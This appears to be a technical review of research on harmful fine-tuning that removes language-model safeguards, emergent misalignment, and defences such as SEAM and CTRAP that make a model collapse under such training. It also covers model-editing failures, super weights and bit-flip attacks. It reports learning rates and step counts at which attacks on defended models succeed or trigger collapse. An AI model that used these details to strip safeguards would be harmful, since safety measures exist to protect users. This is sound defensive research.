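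Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, could also get worse without any change in test scores. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. If fine-tuning raised that probability to 95% without changing how the model ranked the options, its accuracy would stay the same but it would be overconfident.

Fine-tuning that removes safeguards could plausibly damage calibration, as other kinds of training do, but no study seems to have measured this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and training on human feedback damage calibration even when accuracy improves. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that calibration declines after training on human preferences, but leaves open whether training with LoRA has the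 same effect.

Truthfulness should also be tested separately. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Of 15 cases in which fine-tuning did harm, only five showed both emergent misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. Stopping training earlier often avoided the misalignment with an acceptable loss of performance on the task the model was learning.

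### Harmful data or just more training?

Harmless fine-tuning can also lower benchmark scores, so a fall in general ability after harmful fine-tuning doesn't show that the harmful content caused it. For comparison, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes LoRA training on harmless psychological data. GSM8K scores fell significantly in six of eight models, by 25 points in the smallest of them and 12 in a 14-billion-parameter model. Average scores on language and cognitive tasks changed by no more than two points. These GSM8K losses are several times larger than those in the ten-example experiment.

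Fine-tuning can lower a model's score even on the task it is being trained for. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), several chat models got substantially worse at GSM8K after fine-tuning on GSM8K's own training problems. The models may have copied the short solutions in the training set and stopped using a more careful method they had learned earlier.

Researchers can separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of training by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on harmless data with the same settings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses such matched controls with eight open-weight models, because a real change in behaviour is hard to tell apart from a general loss of ability. A model that can no longer follow instructions may also stop refusing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) checks for this in three models that accept speech, whose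 BBH scores changed by −5.3, −4.0 and +0.7 points. In the model that lost 5.3 points, compliance with harmful requests rose by 53 points, far too much for general decline to explain.

Hossain and colleagues found that CTRL, a defence that rewrites training data, reduced the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from about 40% to 8%. As a control, they trained the model on the same mixture of mostly everyday instructions and answers without the rewriting, and it scored 3%. When the prompt contained solved examples, the model repeated the reasoning and answer from one of them instead of answering the new question.

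## Can a model be built to collapse when it is fine-tuned for harm?

Developers have built models whose general test scores drop to chance when somebody fine-tunes them on harmful data. In the published experiments, this collapse took hundreds of steps or more and depended on the learning rate and on which weights the training could change. Ordinary models usually keep most of their ability under the same training, which makes harmful fine-tuning worthwhile for an attacker. A developer who can't stop people from training a released model may still be able to make the harmfully fine-tuned version useless.

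Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea of a model that resists harmful fine-tuning in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). In *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025), Wang, Zhu and Wang describe the goal as weights from which a model can still learn ordinary tasks but gets stuck on harmful ones, because no small change to the weights improves its performance on them. The 2023 method simulates several steps of an attack and trains the model so that its loss on harmful text stays high afterwards. TAR, the defence that ruined a model's GSM8K score, is a later version of this method for language models.

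Despite its name, the 2023 method is meant to make a model learn harmful tasks slowly, not to make its general ability collapse. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (*A Few Steps Further*, 2026) group it with defences that resist harmful training. Of the fifteen defences they survey, only SEAM, CTRAP and SDD let harmful training go ahead and try to make general ability collapse with it.

### Making two gradients oppose each other

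SEAM is the method of Wang and colleagues. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful questions and answers, and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker's step moves the weights by −ηg_a. If the step is small and uses plain gradient descent, the loss on ordinary text changes by about:

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert \cos\varphi$$

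The angle between the two gradients is φ. If they point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and the attacker's step also improves the model on ordinary text. If they point in opposite directions, the loss on ordinary text rises, so descending on harmful data has the effect of gradient ascent on everything else. SEAM trains the model towards the second case with a loss in three parts:

$$L = L_{ul} + \alpha L_{up} + \beta L_{sd}, \qquad L_{sd} = \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

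The self-destructive part, L_sd, is the cosine, so lowering it pushes the gradients toward opposite directions. The unlearning part, L_ul, raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps, and the damage has more time to build up. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of this part to keep it from growing out of control. The utility part, L_up, is the ordinary loss on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same harmful questions, and it keeps the model stable during unlearning. The weights are α = 1 and β = 0.01.

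The researchers also removed each loss term in turn. Without L_up, the model scored close to chance before any attack. Without L_ul, the attack did less damage. Without L_sd, general scores barely moved under attack, so the opposing gradients cause the collapse. Increasing β, the weight on L_sd, made the collapse worse. After the same harmful training, the model scored 47.3% on general tests with β = 0.0001 and 25.1% with β = 0.001.

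### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and these losses on harmful and ordinary text:

$$L_a = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2), \qquad L_b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big((x-2)^2 + y^2\big)$$

The harmful loss is lowest at (0, 0) and the ordinary loss at (2, 0). At (1, 2), their gradients are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), with a cosine of 0.6. At (1, 0.5), the gradients are (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), with a cosine of −0.6. The table shows one step by the attacker from each point, with a learning rate of 0.1.

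| Start | Cosine | Harmful loss | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.6 | 2.50 → 2.03 | 2.50 → 2.23 |
| (1, 0.5) | −0.6 | 0.63 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.71 |

Starting from (1, 2), both losses fall. Starting from (1, 0.5), the attacker's loss falls but the ordinary loss rises. If the attacker continues to (0, 0), the ordinary loss ends at 2 in both cases, which is an improvement for the first model and a threefold increase for the second.

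To get from a point like (1, 2) to one like (1, 0.5), SEAM needs the gradient of the cosine. The cosine is computed from gradients, so its gradient involves second derivatives. The full table of these, the Hessian, has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, that is about 5 × 10^19 entries, far too many to store.

The formula only needs the Hessian multiplied by particular directions, however. Let c be the cosine, and let a bar over a gradient mean that its length has been rescaled to 1:

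$$\nabla L_{sd} = \frac{H_a\delta_a}{\lVert g_a\rVert} + \frac{H_b\delta_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}, \qquad \delta_a = \bar g_b - c\,\bar g_a, \quad \delta_b = \bar g_a - c\,\bar g_b$$

Each product describes how a gradient changes when the weights move a little in one direction. Wang and colleagues estimate it by making that small move and computing the gradient again:

$$H_a\delta_a \approx \frac{g_a(\theta + \epsilon\,\delta_a) - g_a(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

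At (1, 2) in the example, δ_a is (−0.72, 0.36) and δ_b is (0.72, 0.36). Because the losses are quadratic, the estimate gives exactly these two vectors. Adding them and dividing by the gradients' length, 2.24, gives (0, 0.32). Lowering the cosine therefore means reducing y and keeping x fixed, which moves the point towards (1, 0.5).

In a real model, the estimate's error shrinks as ε gets smaller, but if ε is too small, rounding errors dominate. Wang and colleagues used 0.001 and found that 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more either damaged the model before any harmful fine-tuning or made it collapse less during it. SEAM's training took about three times as long with L_sd included.

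### Where does the collapse begin?

Wang and colleagues built most of their self-destructive models from Llama-2-7B-chat, training for 500 steps at a learning rate of 2e-5. They used 4,000 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, which covers 14 kinds of harm, and 4,000 everyday examples from Alpaca. The finished model could still learn ordinary tasks. It scored 17.3% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, compared with 18.8% for the original, and 94.4% against 94.0% on classifying film reviews.

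The standard attack made one pass through 1,000 other BeaverTails pairs in 250 steps of four pairs each, and could change all of the model's weights. The researchers measured general ability as the average score on MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and the easier ARC questions, without solved examples in the prompt. Random guessing would average roughly 25%, because nearly all questions in three of these tests have four options, though the number varies in TruthfulQA. A classifier rated the harmfulness of the model's replies to harmful questions. The scores after training are averages over 20 repetitions, and the retained share is calculated from them.

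| Peak learning rate, 250 steps | Original: harmfulness | Original: general score | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general score | SEAM: retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 51.6% | 5.0 | 50.8% | 100% |
| 2e-5 | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% | 89% |
| 5e-5 | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% | 69% |
| 8e-5 | 80.4 | 49.7% | 5.5 | 39.3% | 55% |
| 1e-4 | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% | 3% |
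| 2e-4 | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% | 6% |

The SEAM model's score above chance fell gradually as the learning rate rose to 8e-5, then nearly disappeared at 1e-4. This last drop is far too large to be noise, since scores varied by only about one point between repetitions. The original model kept at least 93% of its score above chance at every learning rate.

The sample replies changed just as abruptly. The SEAM model refused a harmful request in fluent English after training at 5e-5, but answered the same request with a jumble of short common words and punctuation after training at 1e-4. A harmfulness score near zero therefore reflects a refusal in one row and gibberish in another.

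The test scores are stronger evidence of a broad collapse than gibberish alone, because a model that only wrote badly could still do well on multiple-choice questions. But the average doesn't show the order in which abilities failed. Before the attack, the SEAM model scored 71.5% on ARC, 56.1% on HellaSwag, 45.0% on MMLU and 30.7% on TruthfulQA. The average could be 42.7% even if MMLU had already dropped to chance, because ARC and HellaSwag contribute most of the points above 25%.

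### Could it happen in a few steps?

None of these runs used only a few steps. Wang and colleagues also trained for much longer at lower learning rates, and together the runs show fairly well how much training the collapse takes. The table sorts them by peak learning rate times steps, the rough measure of total weight movement that also fitted the gradient-ascent runs on Yi-6B.

| Peak learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | General score |
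|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 2,500 | 0.0025 | 45.5% |
| 2e-5 | 250 | 0.005 | 47.9% |
| 5e-5 | 250 | 0.0125 | 42.7% |
| 5e-6 | 2,500 | 0.0125 | 40.5% |
| 1e-6 | 12,500 | 0.0125 | 39.2% |
| 8e-5 | 250 | 0.02 | 39.3% |
| 1e-4 | 250 | 0.025 | 25.8% |
| 2e-4 | 250 | 0.05 | 26.6% |
| 1e-6 | 50,000 | 0.05 | 25.7% |
| 5e-6 | 12,500 | 0.0625 | 25.7% |
| 5e-6 | 50,000 | 0.25 | 25.0% |

The three runs with a product of 0.0125 scored within four points of each other, although the longest had fifty times as many steps as the shortest. Every run with a product of at least 0.025 ended within two points of chance. The product is only an approximate measure, because the scores of the two runs with the smallest products are in the wrong order.

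If the pattern held for shorter runs, causing collapse in a hundred steps would take a peak learning rate of about 2.5e-4, slightly above the highest rate that Wang and colleagues tested. Causing it in ten steps would take 2.5e-3. One ordinary update at 1e-3 ruined an unmodified Mistral model, so a collapse at 2.5e-3 would be weak evidence that the trap had caused it.

The threshold is also high compared with direct gradient ascent. The run that turned a chat model's answers into gibberish on TOFU had a product of about 0.0007, roughly a fortieth of what SEAM needed. The trap indirectly works like gradient ascent on ordinary text, and the harmful gradient that drives it shrinks as the model learns the harmful answers.

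### Other models, and other ways of training them

The collapse begins at different learning rates in other models. Each cell below gives the general score of a SEAM model after 250 steps, with its harmfulness score in brackets.

| SEAM model | Before | 2e-5 | 5e-5 | 8e-5 | 1e-4 | 2e-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.3% (6.9) | 56.3% (6.8) | 51.3% (7.9) | 46.6% (7.5) | 25.7% (52.5) | 25.3% (0.0) |
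| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% (6.2) | 60.4% (7.2) | 50.6% (9.6) | 28.3% (2.6) | 22.4% (0.1) | 22.9% (0.0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.0% (6.0) | 50.7% (6.2) | 47.2% (7.2) | 45.5% (6.5) | 40.4% (17.5) | 25.7% (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% (6.7) | 52.9% (6.6) | 35.5% (12.6) | 31.1% (0.0) | 26.6% (16.0) | 26.0% (0.0) |

At 2e-4 all four were at chance, while the versions without SEAM kept at least three quarters of their margin above chance. At 1e-4, however, Llama 3.2 3B kept 59% of its original margin. Adding SEAM also lowered scores more here than in Llama 2, with Llama 3.1 8B losing 6.3 points before any attack.

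Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% and the general score stays above 30%. They report no successes against Llama 2 in their main set of attacks. By the same rule, attacks narrowly succeeded against Llama 3.2 3B at a learning rate of 1e-4 and Llama 3.1 8B at 5e-5, since both models became somewhat more harmful without collapsing. The high harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-3B at 1e-4 is harder to interpret, because the classifier tends to react to words of agreement and the model's general score was at chance.

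Collapse also depends on which weights the training can change. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues list eleven kinds of attack, some with 10,000 harmful examples instead of 1,000. Two of these used LoRA for 25,000 steps, a hundred times as many as the run that destroyed the Llama 2 model. General scores were still 48.6% at a learning rate of 5e-5 and 47.7% at 1e-4. When LoRA adapted more of the model's matrices, the scores dropped to 45.3% and 43.6%. Harmfulness stayed below 10% throughout, so the defence worked without the model collapsing. LoRA restricts how the large matrices can change, which probably keeps the model from moving far along the harmful gradient.

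The collapse also depends on the content of the fine-tuning data. When only a fifth of the examples were harmful and the rest came from Alpaca, the SEAM model scored 50.8% after training at a learning rate of 5e-5, compared with 42.7% when all of them were harmful. In another test, the researchers built the SEAM model with half of the BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other half. Its general score after training at 1e-4 was 33.7%, compared with 25.8% when the attack used the same categories as the defense, and it fell to 26.6% only at 2e-4.

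### CTRAP: one word for every question

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, specify in advance what a collapsed model should write. While training the model to be safe, they compute the weights that one harmful step would produce, and then train the model so that those hypothetical weights predict one fixed token, "error", in every context:

$$L = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - s\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big), \qquad L_{\text{collapse}} = -\text{average of } \log p(\text{error})$$

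The alignment loss keeps the current model helpful and safe. The collapse loss applies to the model after one simulated step of size s.

CTRAP's step size, s, has to suit the real attack. After harmful fine-tuning on 100 examples, harmfulness was 2.2% with s = 0.1, but 12.2% with s = 0.01 and 10.5% with s = 1. After ordinary fine-tuning on three tasks, average accuracy was within a point of that of a model without CTRAP.

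The harmful runs used LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-5, with 20 passes through the data and ten examples per step. Training on 100 to 500 examples therefore took 200 to 1,000 steps, which is also more than a few. For Gemma 2 9B, harmfulness was 2.7% after 200 steps and 11.3% after 1,000, compared with 7.1% and 65.5% for the same model with ordinary safety training.

These figures show that the replies were less harmful, which could mean that the model refused, wrote "error", or did some of each. In their main experiments, Yi and colleagues did not run general tests on the models after harmful training. One sample reply does show a collapse, with three ordinary words followed by "error" repeated to the end.

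That reply fits the formula. But the paper reports that the collapse loss rises when the trap goes off, while under the formula a model that predicts "error" everywhere should have a collapse loss near zero. The authors may have plotted a different quantity or reversed the sign of the loss.

Yi and colleagues argue that a model which only has to predict one token no longer needs to represent its input, so all of its abilities decay. This may happen eventually, but raising the logit for "error" by a large amount in every context would produce the same reply and leave the rest of the model's calculations intact. MMLU scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options would not detect the change. A model that answers "error" to every prompt could therefore have lost far less ability than a SEAM model that fails multiple-choice tests.

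Zloczower and colleagues built a CTRAP model from Zephyr-7B and measured its general ability with the same four tests that Wang and colleagues used. Over a harmful run of 3,375 steps with a peak learning rate of 1e-4, useful here only for comparison, its score fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. The model kept about 77% of its score above chance, so it never came close to collapse. Adding CTRAP had already lowered the score from 66.4% to 57.4%, a larger drop than the attack caused.

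### SDD: good answers to the wrong question

SDD trains a model to give unrelated answers to harmful requests. The hope is that fine-tuning the model to replace those answers with harmful ones will also damage its ability to follow instructions. Any such damage has to spread through the overlap between different inputs, because SDD neither makes the gradients oppose each other nor specifies a collapsed output.

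| Method | What the developer trains | Intended or observed collapse |
|---|---|---|
| SEAM | Harmful and ordinary gradients that point in opposite directions | Common words in no order; four tests at chance |
| CTRAP | A fixed token after a simulated harmful step | "error" repeated until the reply ends |
| SDD | Well-written but unrelated answers to harmful requests | Answers that follow instructions less well |

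A model that collapses as SDD intends might still write good English and retain most of its earlier knowledge, so the term "self-destructive" covers quite different degrees of damage.

### Did anybody try to repair a collapsed model?

Wang and colleagues tried to restore a collapsed model with further fine-tuning, and failed. Their Llama 2 model had collapsed after 250 steps at a learning rate of 1e-4, and its general score was 24.5%, compared with 51.6% for the original model. They fine-tuned it for another 62,500 steps (50 passes over 10,000 examples, eight per step) at a learning rate of 5e-5. The score rose only to 25.5% with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, 24.9% with harmful examples and 25.8% with an equal mixture of the two.

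They estimate that these attempts took 50 times as much training as the attack, though measured by examples processed it was 500 times as much. They conclude that a full repair might take as much training as building a model from scratch. That is a guess, because they tried one learning rate and did not train a fresh model for comparison. Still, the model showed no clear improvement after 62,500 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its abilities were intact and only its output was broken. Yi and colleagues did not try to repair the collapsed model in their main experiments.

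### Does the trap hold if training continues?

Zloczower and colleagues find that these defences usually weaken under continued training. They argue that developers design each defence around limited assumptions about the attacker and cannot enforce it once the weights are public. For example, SEAM trains the model so that its gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but they are not guaranteed to do so after further training changes those weights.

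Defenders of the approach can answer that losing the protection does not always help the attacker. Zloczower and colleagues themselves found that in some cases a model became more harmful only as its general ability declined. They also did not test SEAM, and in Wang and colleagues' longer runs, more training made the collapse deeper. No independent group seems to have repeated those runs.

The CTRAP version of Zephyr went through harmful training and kept most of its general ability, so building in a trap does not ensure that a model collapses. Total collapse has to be shown for a particular model and course of training. For the Llama 2 model with SEAM, the evidence consists of four multiple-choice tests and some unreadable replies. It covers full fine-tuning on harmful data for 250 steps at learning rates of 1e-4 or above, along with a few longer runs at lower rates.

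## How small a change to the weights can disable a model?

Changing one number out of several billion can disable a language model. Fine-tuning usually changes nearly every weight it trains, which makes it hard to tell how much of a collapsed model survives. Researchers have also broken models by editing one fact, deleting one weight or flipping one bit. In those cases they know exactly what changed, so they can work out what is left.

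### One edited fact

Model editing changes a single fact in a model without retraining it, for instance after a country elects a new president. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from 2022, changes one weight matrix W in one layer and treats it as a lookup table. The matrix receives a list of numbers that represents the subject of the fact, called the key k, and turns it into an output called the value. ROME finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that it turns k into v*:

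$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

The matrix C summarises the keys of other text and helps limit the effect on other facts. When ΔW multiplies k, the denominator cancels and leaves v* − Wk, the difference between the target output and the current one. ROME calculates this change in one step, so it updates the weights without an optimizer or a learning rate. In Llama-2-7B, the edited matrix W has about 45 million weights, or 0.7% of the model.

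Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to edit GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights), GPT-J (6 billion) and Llama-2-7B (7 billion). Each edit inserted one false fact from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919, into a fresh copy of the model. They counted a copy as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences passed 1,000, compared with 37 to 68 for the original models. A single edit collapsed GPT-2-XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama-2-7B in 21, which is fewer than one edit in 250 for each model.

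In most of the edits that broke GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. One edit changed Arthur's location from Illinois to California, and another changed Minecraft's creator to IBM. For Llama-2-7B, the subjects were usually names ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr."

For each model, the researchers then ran three tests on the copy with the highest perplexity. One was PIQA, in which the model chooses which of two ways to do an everyday task makes sense. Another was LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

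| Model | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 0% | – |
| GPT-2-XL | 70.8% → 52.7% | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0% | 68 → 179,838 |
| GPT-J | 75.4% → 51.9% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0% | 50 → 184,391 |
| Llama-2-7B | 78.5% → 50.9% | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% | 37 → 7,751 |

In the worst cases, models edited with ROME kept between 3% and 13% of their original margin above chance on PIQA and HellaSwag. Most ROME edits did little harm. For example, Llama-2-7B still scored 78.0% on PIQA after 107 ordinary edits in a row.

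### A division by almost zero

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently traced the collapse to a flaw in ROME's published code. To make an edit work in different contexts, ROME averages the key over several random pieces of text placed before the subject. The code used this averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key without added text in others.

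The denominator stays well above zero when both of its keys are the same, unless that key is tiny, but two different keys can bring it close to zero. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so that it drops out of the formula, and the averaged key is (1, 0). Using that key in both places gives a denominator of 1. If the other key is (0.01, 1) instead, the denominator is 0.01 and the change to the matrix is about 100 times as large. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused a collapse and 9.6 for ordinary ones.

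The two keys differ most when the subject is the first token of the prompt. These models process text from left to right, so the first token has no earlier text to draw on, and its internal representation looks unlike that of any later token. Llama-2-7B avoids the problem because its prompts open with a special marker, but without the marker it collapses on such edits too. The reason for its own 21 failures is still unknown.

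Using the averaged key everywhere prevented the collapse. For the edits that had broken GPT-2-XL, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 71, close to the original 69. Only 5% of those edits took effect, but this rose to 100% when the researchers also put random text before the test prompts. With the corrected code, Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J without a sudden collapse, although general ability still declined gradually.

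ROME's failures are therefore poor evidence that small changes can disable a model, because the edits accidentally changed a single matrix by an enormous amount.

### One deleted weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a much smaller change by setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Setting 7,000 of the model's other largest weights to zero lowered the average only to 69.2%. The researchers call a weight with this effect a super weight, and most of the models they examined had no more than three.

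The paper describes the damaged model's accuracy as reduced to guessing, which slightly overstates the loss. Guessing would average about 29% on these seven tests, and the model kept about 16% of its original margin above chance. On LAMBADA, where the model had to produce a word itself, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

The super weight creates one very large number in the model's internal activity, which later layers pass along almost unchanged. This number helps keep the probability of very common words low. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

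Yu and colleagues also left the weight at zero and restored the large internal number by hand. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering roughly 42% of the loss. That figure is a little uncertain because two of the seven scores match the original model's to two decimal places and may be copying errors.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models:

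| Model | Weights set to zero | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 6% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 73% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% | 0% |

Subramanian and colleagues deleted two weights in each of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal. The evidence is weak because they deleted the largest weights in those models, and Yu and colleagues had already found that a super weight need not be the largest. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, may have a similar weakness. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language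 Models* reports that a very small number of these sub-networks play a pivotal role.

### One flipped bit, and fifty

Computers store each weight as a row of bits, often 16 or 8, and a hardware fault can flip one of them. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion 16-bit weights. In every model, flipping a single bit cut accuracy on MMLU to zero, from starting scores between 53% and 77%. A single flip also cut accuracy to zero on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so these collapses did not require a huge value like those in ROME's failed edits. One of the seven models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had survived the deletion of its two largest weights.

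Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs on only 100 questions and count only exact matches as correct. The scores of zero are far below chance on both tests, which suggests broken output. The flips chosen on MMLU also reduced GSM8K to zero in the two models the team checked, but ARC-Easy fell only from 79% to 32% in Llama 3.1 and from 83% to 41% in Qwen3-8B. If the ARC-Easy test also used 100 questions, random guessing could explain Llama's 32% but is unlikely to explain Qwen's 41%.

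A model can also stay readable while getting most answers wrong. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) flipped 50 bits in an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its GSM8K score fell from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o's rating of how natural the answers sounded, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 66.0 to 61.1 according to the paper's text. The paper's tables instead give 63.0 and list 61.1 for a different method. When asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the altered model named Mauna Kea in a fluent sentence.

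The naturalness rating was lenient, however, because GPT-4o was told to ignore facts, logic and coherence and could give 60 to 80 points to text that might be meaningless. On DROP, a reading test, the rating fell further, from 88.3 to 68.2, and accuracy dropped from 49.3% to 5.1%.

### Can perplexity stand in for benchmarks?

Yang and colleagues measured perplexity because they couldn't run a set of benchmarks on tens of thousands of edited models. To check that it was a fair substitute, they made 23 versions of each of their three models, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000, and ran three to six tests on each version. Versions with higher perplexity generally scored lower on every test.

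Perplexity also indicated damage better than locality, a common measure of whether an edit leaves the answers to unrelated questions unchanged. One edited GPT-2-XL had perfect locality but a perplexity of 6,275 and a PIQA score of 54.6%. Another had a locality of zero but was almost undamaged, with a perplexity of 68 and a PIQA score of 70.8%.

These results support perplexity as a low-compute check for drastic damage, which is all that Yang and colleagues claim for it. But a model can lose most of its score on a benchmark while its perplexity stays well below 1,000. After 107 ordinary edits with another method, MEMIT, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of only 100, but its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%. The 50 bit flips raised perplexity on WikiText only from 19.5 to 60.4, although the model lost almost 90% of its GSM8K score.

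Perplexity can also overstate the damage. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose to 42,024, yet the model kept 73% of its above-chance score on ARC-Easy. A very high perplexity is good evidence that a model can no longer write normal text, but it doesn't show that the model can no longer rank answers. A moderate perplexity is even less informative, because a model can predict ordinary text fairly well and still fail at most tasks.

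### What restoring one number proves

Mistral-7B without its super weight scored at chance on ARC-Easy and, at 49.5%, on Winogrande, a test with two options per question. Its perplexity was infinite. By those measures it had lost everything, but the following argument shows that almost all of its knowledge could still be there:

1. About seven billion other weights have exactly the same values as before.
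2. Putting the deleted value back produces the original model, so every score returns. This follows from arithmetic and needs no experiment.
3. The deleted value takes up 16 bits, and about 33 more are enough to say which weight it belongs to. The whole repair fits into 49 bits, roughly the space of six letters.
4. Six letters can't contain what the model knows about geography, grammar and arithmetic, so nearly all of that must still be in the other weights.
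5. A total fall in scores is therefore compatible with nearly all of the stored knowledge being intact.

The other changes can also be undone with a small record of what was changed. For 50 bit flips, a list of the 50 positions is enough to flip the bits back. A ROME edit adds the outer product of two vectors to a weight matrix, and subtracting that product restores the matrix. For Llama-2-7B, the two vectors contain about 15,000 numbers in total.

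One objection is that a model doesn't really have an ability it can't use, just as an encrypted disk is useless without its key, even if the key is only 256 bits long. Whether an ability counts as suppressed or erased depends on how hard it is to restore. The 49 bits measure the size of the repair but not the effort of finding it, because somebody with only the damaged model has to work out which weight is wrong and what its original value was.

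### Why fine-tuning can be harder to undo

Full fine-tuning changes almost every weight, so the list of corrections needed to restore the original weights is about as long as the model. A list that long could contain everything the model knew, so its length no longer gives a useful upper bound on how much the model has lost.

If only one weight is wrong, correcting it fully restores the model. When errors are spread over many layers, they compound, so fixing part of the model may help little until most of the rest is fixed too.

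Training can also overwrite knowledge, but only if its changes to the weights line up against the pattern that stores it. Suppose a fact depends on a pattern of differences of 0.0001 across the 4,096 weights that feed one output. With inputs of size 1, the pattern can contribute about 0.4 to that output. The TOFU run that ended in gibberish could move each weight by about 0.0003. If those changes had random signs, they would typically add only about 0.02, and the fact would survive. But if they all opposed the pattern, they could cancel it completely, and the weights would keep no separate record of it. Gradient ascent on similar text is more likely than random noise to produce changes that oppose the pattern.

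The choice of weights to change can matter more than the number changed. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 weights of OLMo-1B, the top candidates for super weights, on questions from ARC-Easy. Training took about 420 steps (our calculation) at a learning rate of 1e-4, so the result is useful here only as a comparison with attacks that take a few steps. The model's ARC-Easy score fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, and restoring those 100 weights to their original values would reverse the damage. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer, the score rose to 64.2% in a single run.

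Mistral-7B without its super weight and the collapsed SEAM version of Llama 2 both score at chance on multiple-choice tests. Restoring that one weight would repair Mistral, but long further training did not repair the SEAM model.

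## Can further training bring the lost abilities back?

Brief further training can restore almost all of a collapsed model's measured ability, but it fails when the damage is severe enough. Xu and colleagues damaged two copies of Yi-6B until both solved no grade-school maths problems and scored at chance on a common-sense test. After retraining, one copy returned to within three points of its original scores, but the other did not recover.

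### How the experiment worked

The researchers had each model unlearn text in a series of requests. Each request named some text to remove, and unlearning started from the weights left by the previous request. Yi-6B had to unlearn computer code and abstracts of scientific papers, and Qwen-2.5-7B had to unlearn maths problems.

The comparison covered six methods on Yi-6B. Three used gradient ascent: one alone, one with ordinary training on the retain set, and one with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. Two used negative preference optimization, one with the same penalty and one without. The sixth trained the model to predict random tokens instead of the real ones. All runs used AdamW, with a learning rate that rose over the first tenth of training and then fell to a tenth of its peak.

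After the last unlearning request, the researchers fine-tuned the damaged model on all the text it had unlearned. In some runs they used the retain set or unrelated text instead. They kept this fine-tuning short and did not use the full pretraining data, because enough training on that data would restore any model.

Xu and colleagues' main scores are token-level accuracy on the forget set and the retain set, which they don't define exactly. Token-level accuracy is most likely the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly given the real text before them. Guessing would then score close to zero, because a model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens. An accuracy of 78.9% would mean that the model usually predicts the next token correctly, not that it can recite most of the abstracts.

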